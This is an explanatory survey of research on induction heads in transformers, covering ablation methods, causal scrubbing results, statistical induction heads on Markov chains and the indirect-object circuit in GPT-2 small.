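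Olah also distinguished between a head with several functions and a head with one function that researchers have misdescribed. If a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers turns out to detect floppy ears, the description was wrong, but the neuron still has only one function. Olah thought Redwood's results mostly refined the description of induction, for example by showing that heads match more than one preceding token. The critic later agreed that the results didn't really bear on whether the heads have several functions. Olah considered a head that mainly does one thing still useful to study, because its other functions should interfere only mildly with the analysis.

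*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), more recent work at Anthropic, gives an example of the kind of refinement he had in mind. It reports induction scores for Claude Haiku 3.5 computed on ordinary text instead of random tokens. High-scoring heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. At the end of "gleam" in a poem, one head attended to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matched the "ee" sound at the end of a line, and its OV circuit copied the line break, as a literal induction head's would. This looks like the same function with a broader kind of match.

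Ordinary text is closer to what the model normally processes, but it has the "Barack Obama" problem that random tokens avoid. The score used by Luger and colleagues counts only exact token matches, so it doesn't measure the looser kind of induction either.

Luger and colleagues also found a head that clearly has several functions, though it isn't an induction head. Earlier research had found that it helps track line width. On a wider range of text, it also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw. They examined the poetry head in less detail, mainly through a text on which it was especially active, so it could have other functions.

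## Testing the explanation of induction by intervention

The random-token test and the eigenvalues show that trained models contain heads capable of induction, with weights that fit the four-step circuit. They don't show how much a model relies on this circuit when it predicts ordinary text. In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, a second-layer head's attention score is a sum of 9 × 9 = 81 terms, and the four-step account uses only one of them. That term could have the properties the account predicts even if the other terms strongly affected where the head attends.

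Researchers can test the explanation of induction by changing something inside the model while it runs and measuring how much worse its predictions get. Damaging part of the supposed circuit should increase the loss, but this is a weak test, because removing the previous-token head would increase the loss under any explanation in which that head matters. A harder test is to change everything outside the supposed circuit. If the loss stays the same, the explanation probably leaves out nothing important for those texts.

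### What each kind of ablation removes

Ablation means removing or replacing the output of part of a model. In a made-up example, a head writes 9 in one direction of the residual stream if the current token has appeared before and 11 if it hasn't, and the two cases are equally common. Later heads have learned to work with values around 10.

- Zero ablation replaces the output with 0. Later heads lose the information about repetition, but they also get a value far below any they met in training, so they may malfunction for unrelated reasons.
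- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 10. This keeps the usual level and removes the information, although the head itself never writes 10.
- Resampling ablation uses the head's output on another, randomly chosen text. The value is still 9 or 11, but it no longer depends on the current text.

Researchers can also ablate a head while keeping all attention patterns the same as in a normal run. This removes the head's contribution to the logits and to the value vectors of later heads, but preserves its effect on where those heads attend. Ablating a previous-token head this way leaves the induction head still attending to the right token.

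Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling over zero and mean ablation. When researchers call a part unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current text, not that the model would work without it. Zero and mean ablation test a slightly different model, with unpredictable results. For example, a model that estimates quantities might give higher answers when an irrelevant part is set to its average value. Mean ablation would then make that part look useful on data where the estimates are already too high, and harmful where they are too low.

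Resampling has its own drawback, because it adds wrong information as well as removing the right information. If an induction head's output on a news report is replaced with its output on a recipe, the new output might raise the logit of "flour". Some of the extra loss then comes from promoting "flour" rather than from failing to promote the right word.

Ablating whole induction heads can show how much a model's in-context learning depends on them, but not how they find the right token. Researchers have to intervene on the separate paths into and out of a head to test that.

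### Removing paths by their length

The 2021 paper used frozen attention patterns to measure how much V-composition matters. Let H₁ and H₂ stand for the combined action of all the heads in the first and second layers. With the patterns fixed, a two-layer model computes

W_U (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U (H₁ + H₂) W_E + W_U H₂ H₁ W_E

The right-hand side contains the direct path, the paths through one head, and the paths through two heads joined by V-composition. Nobody can remove the last term directly, because the model never computes it separately. Elhage and colleagues instead isolated it using the repeated runs described earlier, in which each run inserts the head outputs saved from the previous run. Each additional run allows paths through one more head, so the method also works for deeper models.

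In an invented example, the residual stream is a single number. The embedding is 10, the first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 0.2, and the second-layer head multiplies what it reads by 0.5. In the first run with frozen patterns, both heads read 10. Their outputs, 2 and 5, are saved but not added to the stream, which stays at 10. The second run adds the saved outputs, so the stream becomes 10 + 2 + 5 = 17. In this run the second-layer head reads 12 and produces 6, which is saved for the third run. There the stream becomes 10 + 2 + 6 = 18, the same as in the full model. The path through both heads therefore contributes 18 − 17 = 1.

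The real algorithm compares the loss after each run. With twelve heads per layer there are 144 virtual heads, and their effects could have added up even if each was too small to notice. The small difference in loss that Elhage and colleagues found makes this unlikely for their two-layer model. They still suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

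The result doesn't test the induction circuit's central step, in which the previous-token head affects the induction head's keys, because the frozen patterns preserve that effect in full.

### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing extends resampling ablation from single components to a complete explanation. Researchers write down which inputs each component depends on and what information it takes from them. They then replace everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct.

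If a component is supposed to be irrelevant, its output can be replaced with its output on any other text. If it is supposed to represent a particular fact, such as whether a number is greater than 3, the replacement can come from any text in which that fact is the same. The algorithm starts at the model's output and works backwards, making as many replacements as the explanation allows in a single run.

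The usual score is the share of loss recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the relevant information is missing altogether.

As an invented example, suppose we want to test whether an induction head's query depends only on the current token's embedding, using a set of texts like "Ana Silva … Ana". We keep the embedding of the last "Ana" but replace the first-layer heads' contributions to the query with those computed on a recipe. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 3.0 when all the induction head's inputs come from the recipe, and 2.3 with the mixed query. The share recovered is then (3.0 − 2.3) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 70%. This score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. A mixed-query loss of 3.2 would give −20%, and one of 1.9 would give 110%.

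### The naive account of induction recovers 35%

Redwood's researchers applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Position information entered only the queries and keys, as in the 2021 models. The researchers used attention patterns on short texts to pick out two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first.

They used 300-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and kept only the predictions made at tokens where induction tends to help. To choose these tokens, they compared bigram predictions with a simple induction rule. The rule starts from the bigram probability that B follows A. For each earlier A, it adds a constant β to the log-odds of B if B came next, and subtracts β if another token did. For example, if the bigram probability is 10%, β = 1, and A was followed earlier by B twice and by another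 token once, the probability of B rises to 23%. They selected a token A if the rule's average loss on the token after A was lower than that of bigrams by at least a small margin.

The selection depended only on the current token, not on whether induction would give the right answer in a particular passage. The study therefore also tests what determines when the model uses induction.

The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when both induction heads received an unrelated passage as input instead. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token fell from about 85% to 81%. All the percentages in the study are shares of this 0.053 increase in loss.

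The naive hypothesis was the four-step circuit, which the researchers divided into three claims:

- The induction heads' values depend only on token embeddings. This recovered 90%.
- Their queries depend only on token embeddings. This recovered 51%.
- Their keys depend only on what the previous-token head brings from one position back, and that head's attention pattern doesn't vary with the text in any way that matters. This recovered 79%.

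Redwood Research reports that with all three restrictions in place, the model recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The result didn't surprise the researchers. They had asked some of the people who wrote the 2022 induction-heads paper to guess the figure, and the guesses were roughly right.

### What the naive account leaves out

The researchers then allowed more information to reach the induction heads, one step at a time. The table shows the share recovered when they restricted only the queries, only the keys, only the values, or all three.

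| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three positions for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

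The first refinement accounts for attention to the current token. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the token they are updating, which adds a transformed copy of its embedding to the residual stream. The induction heads can learn to read this copy along with the original. The researchers therefore let the queries and values include what every first-layer head carries from the current position, and the keys include what each carries from the previous one. They took the attention weights from the unrelated passage, so only the heads' usual behaviour could help. This raised the total to 62%.

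Next, they let the queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it. An induction head can then respond more strongly to "X A B … X A", where two tokens match, than to "A B … A". The keys could also help the head favour certain B tokens. This brought the total to 76%, and fewer positions gave clearly worse results.

Three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token caused most of the remaining problem. At the word "Democratic", for example, such a head attends to that word and all its earlier occurrences. A first-layer head reads only embeddings, so it gets the same information from any of these copies. But the copies are at different places in the unrelated passage, so attention weights taken from that passage apply to the wrong words. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head intact, the total reached 91%.

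Leaving heads intact explains little about what they do, so the researchers tested a more specific claim, that the three heads might as well always attend to the current token. They calculated what each head would output in that case, then took the difference between that and its actual output from the unrelated passage. They also reinstated the earlier restriction on the previous-token head. Together, these changes recovered 86%, the final figure in the main post.

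An appendix lists exceptions to the previous-token head's usual behavior. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention weights only within each group. This raised the total to 89%, although they consider the two groups too crude because atypical positions differ from one another. For example, the head attends more to the current token at a full stop, but two tokens back after "a".

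Given these results, the low score for queries looks less damaging to the original account. With three recent tokens and the simplified heads, the queries alone recover 97%, so they still mainly contain information about which tokens are there. The naive account was wrong about how that information reaches the induction heads, and it omitted the match on additional tokens. The 79% for keys supports the 2021 paper's main mechanism, K-composition with a previous-token head. The 90% for values fits that paper's finding that V-composition matters little, though the model and measure are different.

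### What the percentages mean

The choice of baseline strongly affects the score. In a companion study of a model that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research calculated the baseline loss, L_random, by shuffling the correct answers. For induction, the baseline cut off only the two induction heads from the text. If the baseline loss had been 10 instead of 0.213, the naive circuit would have scored over 99% with the same predictions. Percentages from studies with different baselines are therefore not comparable.

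Vaguer hypotheses also tend to score higher because they permit fewer replacements. If we claim that every part of the model matters, causal scrubbing replaces nothing and recovers 100%. In the parenthesis study, adding either of two detailed claims to a basic hypothesis gave 88% or 84%, but adding both gave 72%. The minimal circuit's 35% is therefore good evidence that it is incomplete in Redwood's model. The refined account's 89% is weaker evidence that the account is right, because it allows more information through and the researchers repeatedly adjusted it to fit that one model.

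Even a specific hypothesis can score well for the wrong reason. Some models contain heads that suppress a rule in cases where it doesn't apply. If the test texts include only cases where the rule works, those heads only make predictions worse, so leaving them out of the explanation improves its score. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. Because the score compares only average losses, a scrubbed model could match the original model's loss while making its mistakes on different texts.

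A few months after publication, one of the Redwood authors wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the numbers. He suggested judging explanations by their uses, such as finding inputs on which a model fails. Shlegeris later called the score by far the most reasonable one available, but said the work's main contribution was negative. It helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and he doubts anyone will produce very faithful explanations of non-toy models.

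*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Shlegeris, Nanda and Ryan Greenblatt, includes the more hopeful view that an explanation can be useful if it covers an important part of what a model does. The original account of induction arguably meets that standard. It correctly predicts which earlier token these heads attend to, although it leaves out several of the signals they use to find that token.

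### Matching more than one token

Redwood's 62% and 76% differ because of the additional positions, but they don't show how a head compares several tokens. The 2021 paper suggests a mechanism. If one first-layer head brings the previous token to the query and another brings the token two positions back to the key, the attention score gains a term

W(t_(i−1), t_(j−2))

Here i is the current position and j is the position the induction head might attend to. In "X A B … X A", this term compares the two X's, while the usual induction term compares the two A's.

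*Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, by Farrell, tests this in a two-layer attention-only model from the TransformerLens library. The test sequences are random tokens in the form "A X B … C X D … A X". X has already appeared before both B and D, so only the A in front of the last X shows that B should come next. Farrell also lengthened the shared part from one token to as many as four. A pattern of length 2 ("A B") has no shared part, so the model only has to continue "A B C D A".

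| Sequence length | Probability of B | Probability of D | Average logit of B minus logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The preference for B shrinks with each additional token and disappears at length 6. This matches the range of one first-layer head, which spreads its attention over the previous four or five tokens, with a peak two tokens back.

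To see which heads mattered, Farrell replaced the last A with C, which made D the right answer. He then restored the original output of one head at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards B. The induction head mattered at every length. At length 3, both the previous-token head and the averaging head also mattered. At lengths 4 and 5, the averaging head mattered most. This makes sense because, at those lengths, the token just before the last one is part of the shared stretch and no longer helps distinguish B from D.

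An average can lose the order of its tokens. If the head gives P and Q 40% of its attention each, it writes the same vector after "P Q" as after "Q P". With weights of 50% and 30%, the two vectors differ but are still similar. Farrell tested for this with a sequence where "A Y X" came before B, "C X" came before Y, and the text ended in "Y A X". The model's logit for B was 5.61 higher than its logit for Y, even though A and Y were in the opposite order.

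Farrell doesn't consider this conclusive, and a head partly sensitive to order could give the same result, since C doesn't occur near the end. A better test would use the same tokens in both orders, as in "P Q X B … Q P X D … P Q X". A model that ignored order would predict B and D equally, apart from any general bias toward earlier or later positions.

### Explanations fitted to narrow data

Farrell's random sequences and Redwood's selected tokens both favour induction, so the same heads might do something else on other text. Olah has this worry from his experience with arithmetic, where a promising explanation failed on the full range of training text. He is more concerned that such explanations are misleading than that they are incomplete. In a real language model, several functions may share the same heads, and some of those functions may be inactive on the chosen texts. Olah would therefore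 sometimes prefer to train a small model on the narrow task, because the task then covers everything the model has learned, though such a model may not resemble a real one.

A Redwood researcher replied that he mostly agreed, and that training a model for a chosen task and then interpreting it was a good default. But sometimes the question is narrow, for instance when a model behaves strangely on one kind of input. The explanation will then probably have to refer to the model's behaviour on other inputs as well. Shlegeris thought that the 2021 account of induction had the same limitation, but granted that induction is useful on a far wider range of text than most tasks researchers study.

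Strictly, Redwood's hypothesis covers only the tokens on the list, so results on other tokens can't refute it. However, a reader who wants to know what the heads do in general needs a test on every token. The researchers say the share of loss recovered is lower in that test, but they don't give the figure.

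## Induction heads that count frequencies in the context

An induction head that matches on only one token and doesn't favour recent matches divides its attention equally among all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Its output is an average over those tokens, so each distinct token contributes in proportion to how often it followed the current one.

Suppose the current token is A, and earlier in the text B followed A three times and C followed it once. If the head ignores everything else, each of these four tokens gets a quarter of the attention, so the average contains 0.75 of B and 0.25 of C. In general, let n(a, c) be the number of times that c has followed a in the text. When the current token is a, the average gives c a share of

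n(a, c) / Σ_x n(a, x)

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, call heads that do this statistical induction heads.

The model still has to turn these frequencies into logits. If the OV circuit multiplies them by 6, as in the hand-built circuit above, B gets 4.5 and C gets 1.5, and the softmax makes B about 20 times as likely as C, when it should be three times as likely. With B and C as the only options, a factor of 2.2 gives the right ratio here, but it turns frequencies of 90% and 10% into probabilities of 85% and 15%. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in their construction and say that a linear approximation comes close to the best possible loss in practice.

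### A task with new statistics in every prompt

Edelman and colleagues generate each sequence from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. They choose each chain's probabilities at random to rule out memorised word statistics, as random tokens do in the test for induction heads. Most of their experiments use two or three symbols and sequences of 100 tokens.

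For the text "A B A B A C A B A", simple strategies give very different predictions:

| Basis of the prediction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| How often each token occurs | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| What followed "A" | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| What followed "B A" | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Counting single tokens (the unigram strategy) makes A the most likely next token, although A has never followed A. Counting what followed "A" (the bigram strategy) avoids this mistake. Counting what followed "B A" doesn't help in a Markov chain, because the token before the current one adds no information about the next, and the longer context reduces the number of useful observations from four to two.

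The bigram frequencies aren't quite the best estimate either, since four observations can't show that A never follows A. When every possible set of probabilities is equally likely in advance, the best estimate from the observed transitions adds one to each count. With k symbols, it is

(n(a, c) + 1) / (Σ_x n(a, x) + k)

This gives probabilities of 4/7 (57%) for B, 2/7 (29%) for C and 1/7 (14%) for A. The ones added to the counts matter less as the text gets longer.

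### The stages of training

Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer can compute the bigram frequencies in its context. Their construction uses the familiar circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head, with attention scores large enough that tokens that don't match receive almost no attention. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

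They therefore also trained two-layer attention-only models on the task. The models came close to the best possible loss, in three stages:

1. At first, they gave every symbol about the same probability.
2. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram strategy and improved only slightly for a long time.
3. After a second rapid drop, it was close to the level of the bigram strategy.

A similar loss could be a coincidence, so the researchers also compared the predictions. During the plateau, the model's probabilities were much closer to those of the unigram strategy. Around the second drop, they moved towards the bigram strategy and away from the unigram one. Ten training runs with different random seeds all followed this pattern, although the second drop came at different times.

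The attention patterns also changed, from nearly uniform at the start to more specific by the end. Each token in the first layer then attended to the token before it, and the last token in the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of itself. Both the predictions and the attention patterns of the trained models match the circuit from the proof, which is good evidence that the models use it. A one-layer model never had the second drop and didn't reach the right solution.

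*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited training data and don't test how well their models perform on a different distribution of chains. They do report the loss on two other distributions, one with independent tokens and one in which all symbols are equally common in the long run. But they generated new training sequences throughout, so their results don't show what happens when a model sees the same few chains repeatedly.

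### Does the unigram stage help?

The unigram stage could help the model reach the bigram solution or hinder it. To investigate, Edelman and colleagues varied how useful single-token counts were in the training data. For example, if a chain with two symbols switches from either symbol to the other 90% of the time, both are equally common in the long run. Their overall frequencies are then almost useless for predicting the next symbol, while the current symbol is very informative.

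Models learned much faster, without a long plateau, when they were trained on data where a unigram strategy wasn't useful. This held even when they were tested on the original distribution. The unigram stage therefore isn't necessary, and it may delay the bigram solution. The experiment can't fully separate this delay from other effects of the new data, such as how much information each sequence contains about pairs of tokens.

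The researchers also analysed a simplified model without a softmax. Its first layer has one number for each distance back in the sequence, and its second layer has a table of scores for matching tokens. They prove that, with two symbols, the table already gives identical tokens higher scores after the first step of training, but the first layer gives the current token a larger number than the previous one. If the table is still nearly uniform at this point, the model is close to counting single tokens. The previous token gets the largest number in the first layer only after the second step.

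They also prove that training can reach the bigram solution in two steps, given suitable learning rates and a switch to specially chosen chains for the second step. This shows that training can find the right weights, not just that such weights exist, but it applies only to the simplified model. In experiments, that model spends little or no time at the unigram stage, so it may not fully explain the transformer's long plateau. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers another explanation for the plateau. Strategies that use too little context are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero, so training changes the weights slowly.

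The simplified model makes the surprising prediction that, during training, the first layer starts to favour looking back any odd number of tokens, although only a distance of one is useful in the end. Edelman and colleagues saw this pattern in their transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. In a chain that switches 90% of the time, tokens one apart differ 90% of the time and tokens three apart differ 76% of the time, but tokens two apart are the same 82% of the time. In a chain that stays on the same symbol 90% of the time, tokens one, two or three apart are usually the same. Looking back three tokens therefore gives a weaker version of the right relationship in both chains, while looking back two gives the wrong relationship in the chain that switches.

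### Longer contexts

The same approach works when the next token depends on the last two tokens instead of one. Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only models with three heads per layer on 200-token sequences of this kind. The models went through four stages, predicting first from no information, then from single tokens, then from pairs (bigrams) and finally from triples. Models with only one head per layer never did better than the bigram strategy.

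*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers with only one head each can match any fixed number k of preceding tokens, assuming the model has MLPs and layer normalisation. The attention score must be highest exactly where the preceding k tokens match the last k tokens of the text. The paper first gives a simpler construction with two heads in the first layer. At each position, one head encodes the latest k tokens, including the current one, and the other encodes the k tokens before the current one. The induction head in the second layer compares the first encoding at the end of the text with the second encoding at every position.

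The first-layer heads preserve the order of the tokens by giving each token three times the weight of the one after it. The context "P Q" becomes three parts P and one part Q, and "Q P" becomes the reverse. The induction head computes the cosine of the angle between two encodings, which is 1 for identical contexts and (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 0.6 for these two. Multiplying the cosine by a large enough number makes the head attend only to exact matches.

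This proof is consistent with the failure of Edelman and colleagues' single-head models, which had no MLPs. It doesn't show that training would find the construction, and the paper's result about training covers only one-token contexts in a simplified model.

### Partial matches and smoothing

Exact matches become rare as the context to be matched gets longer. With five symbols there are 25 possible pairs, so a text of 64 tokens contains each pair only two or three times on average. Long before transformers, language modelers dealt with this problem by smoothing, which adjusts raw counts so that unseen continuations still get some probability. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction head can do something similar if its attention scores are not too large.

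Their construction has k previous-token-style heads in the first layer, which copy the tokens one place back, two places back and so on. A single head in the second layer compares these tokens with the last k tokens of the text. Each place that matches adds a number to the attention score, β₁ for the most recent token, β₂ for the one before it, and so on. Position s, which holds the token x_s, therefore gets the weight

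w_s = exp(sum of β_r over the places r that match)

and the predicted probability of c is

P(c) = (sum of w_s over positions where x_s = c) / (sum of all w_s)

For the text "A B A B A C A B A" and a context of two tokens, let each match multiply the weight by 3:

| Preceding pair | Next token | Matches with "B A" | Weight | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B A" | B | Both tokens | 9 | 1 |
| "B A" | C | Both tokens | 9 | 1 |
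| "C A" | B | The recent token | 3 | 1 |
| "A B" | A | None | 1 | 3 |
| "A C" | A | None | 1 | 1 |

The total weight is 25, of which B gets 12, C gets 9 and A gets 4. The head therefore predicts B with 48% probability, C with 36% and A with 16%. Exact matches alone would give B and C 50% each. The partial match "C A B" adds weight to B, and the positions without any match give A some probability.

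This resembles Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a method from 1980 that mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths. That method mixes them in fixed proportions, while the head's proportions depend on how many matches the text contains. If the full context has never occurred, the head automatically relies on partial matches. It can also use a match on the older token alone, which Jelinek-Mercer smoothing ignores.

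A start token provides a second form of smoothing. In the construction, its vector contains an equal share of every symbol, and the head gives it a fixed attention score. This adds the same amount to the count of every possible next token. With exact matching and one added to each count, the predictions in the example become 40% for B, 40% for C and 20% for A.

D'Angelo and colleagues compared the construction with trained two-layer transformers on chains with five symbols and a context of two tokens. Some of the trained models had a simplified architecture that keeps each head's output separate, and others were standard transformers with MLPs and layer normalisation. In the first task, the probabilities after each pair of tokens were unrelated to those after any other pair, so the best strategy was to add a constant to the counts. Without a start token, a version of the construction using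 only exact matches did poorly on short texts. Softer matching brought it close to the best possible predictions, and the trained models did about as well.

How soft the matching should be depends on the length of the text. According to the approximate formula in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, a full match should count about 59 times as much as no match in a text of 64 tokens, but about 7,200 times as much in one of 1,024 tokens. Longer texts contain enough exact matches for the head to rely on them. With a start token, exact matching was nearly optimal even in short texts, and the trained models again learned a similar solution.

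In the second task, pairs that ended in the same token tended to have similar successors, so partial matches were informative. All the models did better than any method that added a fixed amount to exact counts. The construction matched the fully trained transformers with only two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂. Training made β₁ larger than β₂, which makes sense because pairs that shared their recent token were more closely related than pairs that shared their older token. D'Angelo and colleagues don't prove that the learned values are optimal.

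The attention patterns support the same explanation. In the second task, the standard transformer's first-layer heads copied from one and two places back, and its second layer attended to both full and partial matches. The evidence from the first task without a start token is somewhat weaker, because the trained model examined in detail began with copying heads in its first layer. The proofs cover only the simplified architecture, and the authors leave larger models and natural text to future work.

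### Choosing how far back to look

In all these tasks, the relevant tokens are the most recent ones, and the model has to estimate what usually follows them. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) instead uses the same transition probabilities in every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights. The lag, which is the distance between the next token and the earlier token that determines its probabilities, varies between sequences. If the possible lags are 1, 2 and 3, for example, the model has to work out from the sequence which one applies.

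The paper gives a three-layer construction for this task that only has to choose between the lags. Treating the task as an ordinary one with a context of three tokens would require estimating 5⁴ = 625 probabilities from each text when there are five symbols.

- In the first layer, each token attends to the earlier tokens at all the possible lags, in proportion to how likely each is to produce it. Suppose B follows A with a probability of 80% and C with a probability of 20%. In "C A B", the B then gives lag 1 a score of 0.8 and lag 2 a score of 0.2, if these are the only options.
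- In the second layer, several heads gather these scores from the whole text. Each head reads tokens at regular intervals, so that scores for different lags don't get mixed up.
- The third layer averages the scores for each lag and attends to the token at the lag with the highest average. The output matrix then looks up what usually follows that token.

The averages don't need to differ much. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, and the third layer multiplies them by 100, the attention weights differ by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

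Unlike an ordinary induction head, this circuit never matches the current token to an earlier copy. The last step is similar, since evidence from the context determines which token a head copies.

The proof shows that a three-layer transformer can carry out this procedure, but the procedure finds the right lag in long texts only if that lag has the highest average score. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that it does only in special cases, such as when there are two possible lags. They also tested 1,000 random sets of transition probabilities with 12 possible lags, and the right lag had the highest average score every time.

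Trained three-layer models performed about as well as the construction, and about as well as choosing the most likely lag directly. The attention patterns in their first and third layers were almost the same as the construction's. Those in the second layer were similar but not identical, probably because there are many ways to gather the scores. With only one head in that layer, the trained models did better than the single-head construction, and the researchers couldn't explain how.

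None of the two-layer models solved the task, whether they had one or three heads in each layer. Models with four or five layers did no better than those with three. This suggests that three layers are needed in practice, but the paper doesn't prove that two layers can't solve the task.

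## Building explanations of other behaviour from these parts

Explaining a behaviour from scratch takes a lot of work, so it would help if researchers could reuse parts they already understand. Such a part, or primitive, should recur across models and have a role known well enough that we can work out its output from its input. Researchers should also be able to use it in a larger explanation without deriving it again.

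Recurrence is the easiest of these conditions to meet. Heads in many models pass the induction test, and skip-trigrams also appear outside the 2021 models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes heads in a small transformer that specialise in skip n-grams, which extend skip-trigrams to other lengths. It is harder to show that a pattern keeps its role, because later layers can use a head's output for something new.

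### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. On sentences made from 15 templates with random names, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all the sentences.

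The core of the circuit has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went". Both write information about where the first "John" was.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and collect this information. Their output changes the queries of later heads.
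3. Name-mover heads attend to names and copy them to the output. The changed queries steer them away from "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They ran the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names and saved one head's output. They inserted this output into the original run, but let it reach only one chosen target, such as the name movers' queries. If the logit difference fell, that connection mattered.

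The circuit reuses previous-token heads and induction heads. Two previous-token heads affected the induction heads' keys at "went", as the four-step account of induction predicts. No head had a significant effect through the induction heads' queries at the second "John". GPT-2 small therefore seems to use the K-composition design rather than pointer arithmetic on these sentences. The researchers relied on the random-token test instead of repeating the 2021 analysis of the weights. In that test, the two main induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9 (layer and head number), had two of the five highest prefix-matching scores. Both were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the repeated token.

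However, the circuit uses the output of these heads in a new way. Copying "went" doesn't help to predict "Mary". To find out what the later heads respond to, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on altered sentences. This allowed them to change the position of the repeated name and its identity separately. The resulting difference between the two names' logits was roughly

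2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 if the position is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the correct identity, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. If only the position is reversed, the formula gives −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), so the model prefers "John". Position therefore matters more than identity. When the researchers altered the position information in the duplicate-token and induction heads instead, the effect was at least 88% as large. Changing the repeated name without changing its position had less than 8% of the effect.

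Wang and colleagues suspect that the position information is mainly the distance between the two occurrences of the name, but they didn't investigate how the induction heads provide it. The templates allow another explanation, because the word after the subject's first mention is always "and" if the subject comes first, and a verb if it comes second. An induction head that copied this word would also give later heads the information needed to avoid the right name.

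### How complete the circuit is

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, but left the MLPs in place, 87% of the logit difference remained. The induction heads clearly contributed. Without them, the circuit's logit difference was 0.97, and restoring one of them, head 5.5, raised it to 2.12.

A circuit can reproduce the model's answers and still omit some of what the model does. To test for this, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or by class. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The model has other ways to get the answer. For example, knocking out all three name movers lowered the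 logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

The explanation led to the correct prediction that repeating "Mary" as well would cause more errors, since the model should avoid repeated names. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. This is only modest support, since Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

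### Using the circuit for other tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds that most components of the indirect-object circuit also take part in a seemingly different task, in which the model reads a description of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues also found that the model still used the circuit when they varied the wording of the indirect-object prompts, but with additional inputs. The 2026 paper warns against assuming that a circuit will or will not be reused in a new setting.

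Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used the known circuit to explain why GPT-2 small becomes less reliable at recalling an item from a list as the list grows, and why its accuracy depends heavily on the item's position. They started from the connection between the S-inhibition heads and a name mover. Composition scores for whole heads were too noisy, so they split each head's matrix into 64 parts that each write in a single direction, and found that one part usually stood out. They could make the name mover avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were, by scaling a single direction in head 8.10.

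The model tracks positions in a list using a three-dimensional space of this kind, which becomes more crowded as the list gets longer. Intervening on this mechanism often improved accuracy by over 20%. This is a good example of using a primitive, because Merullo and colleagues didn't have to work out the heads' roles again.

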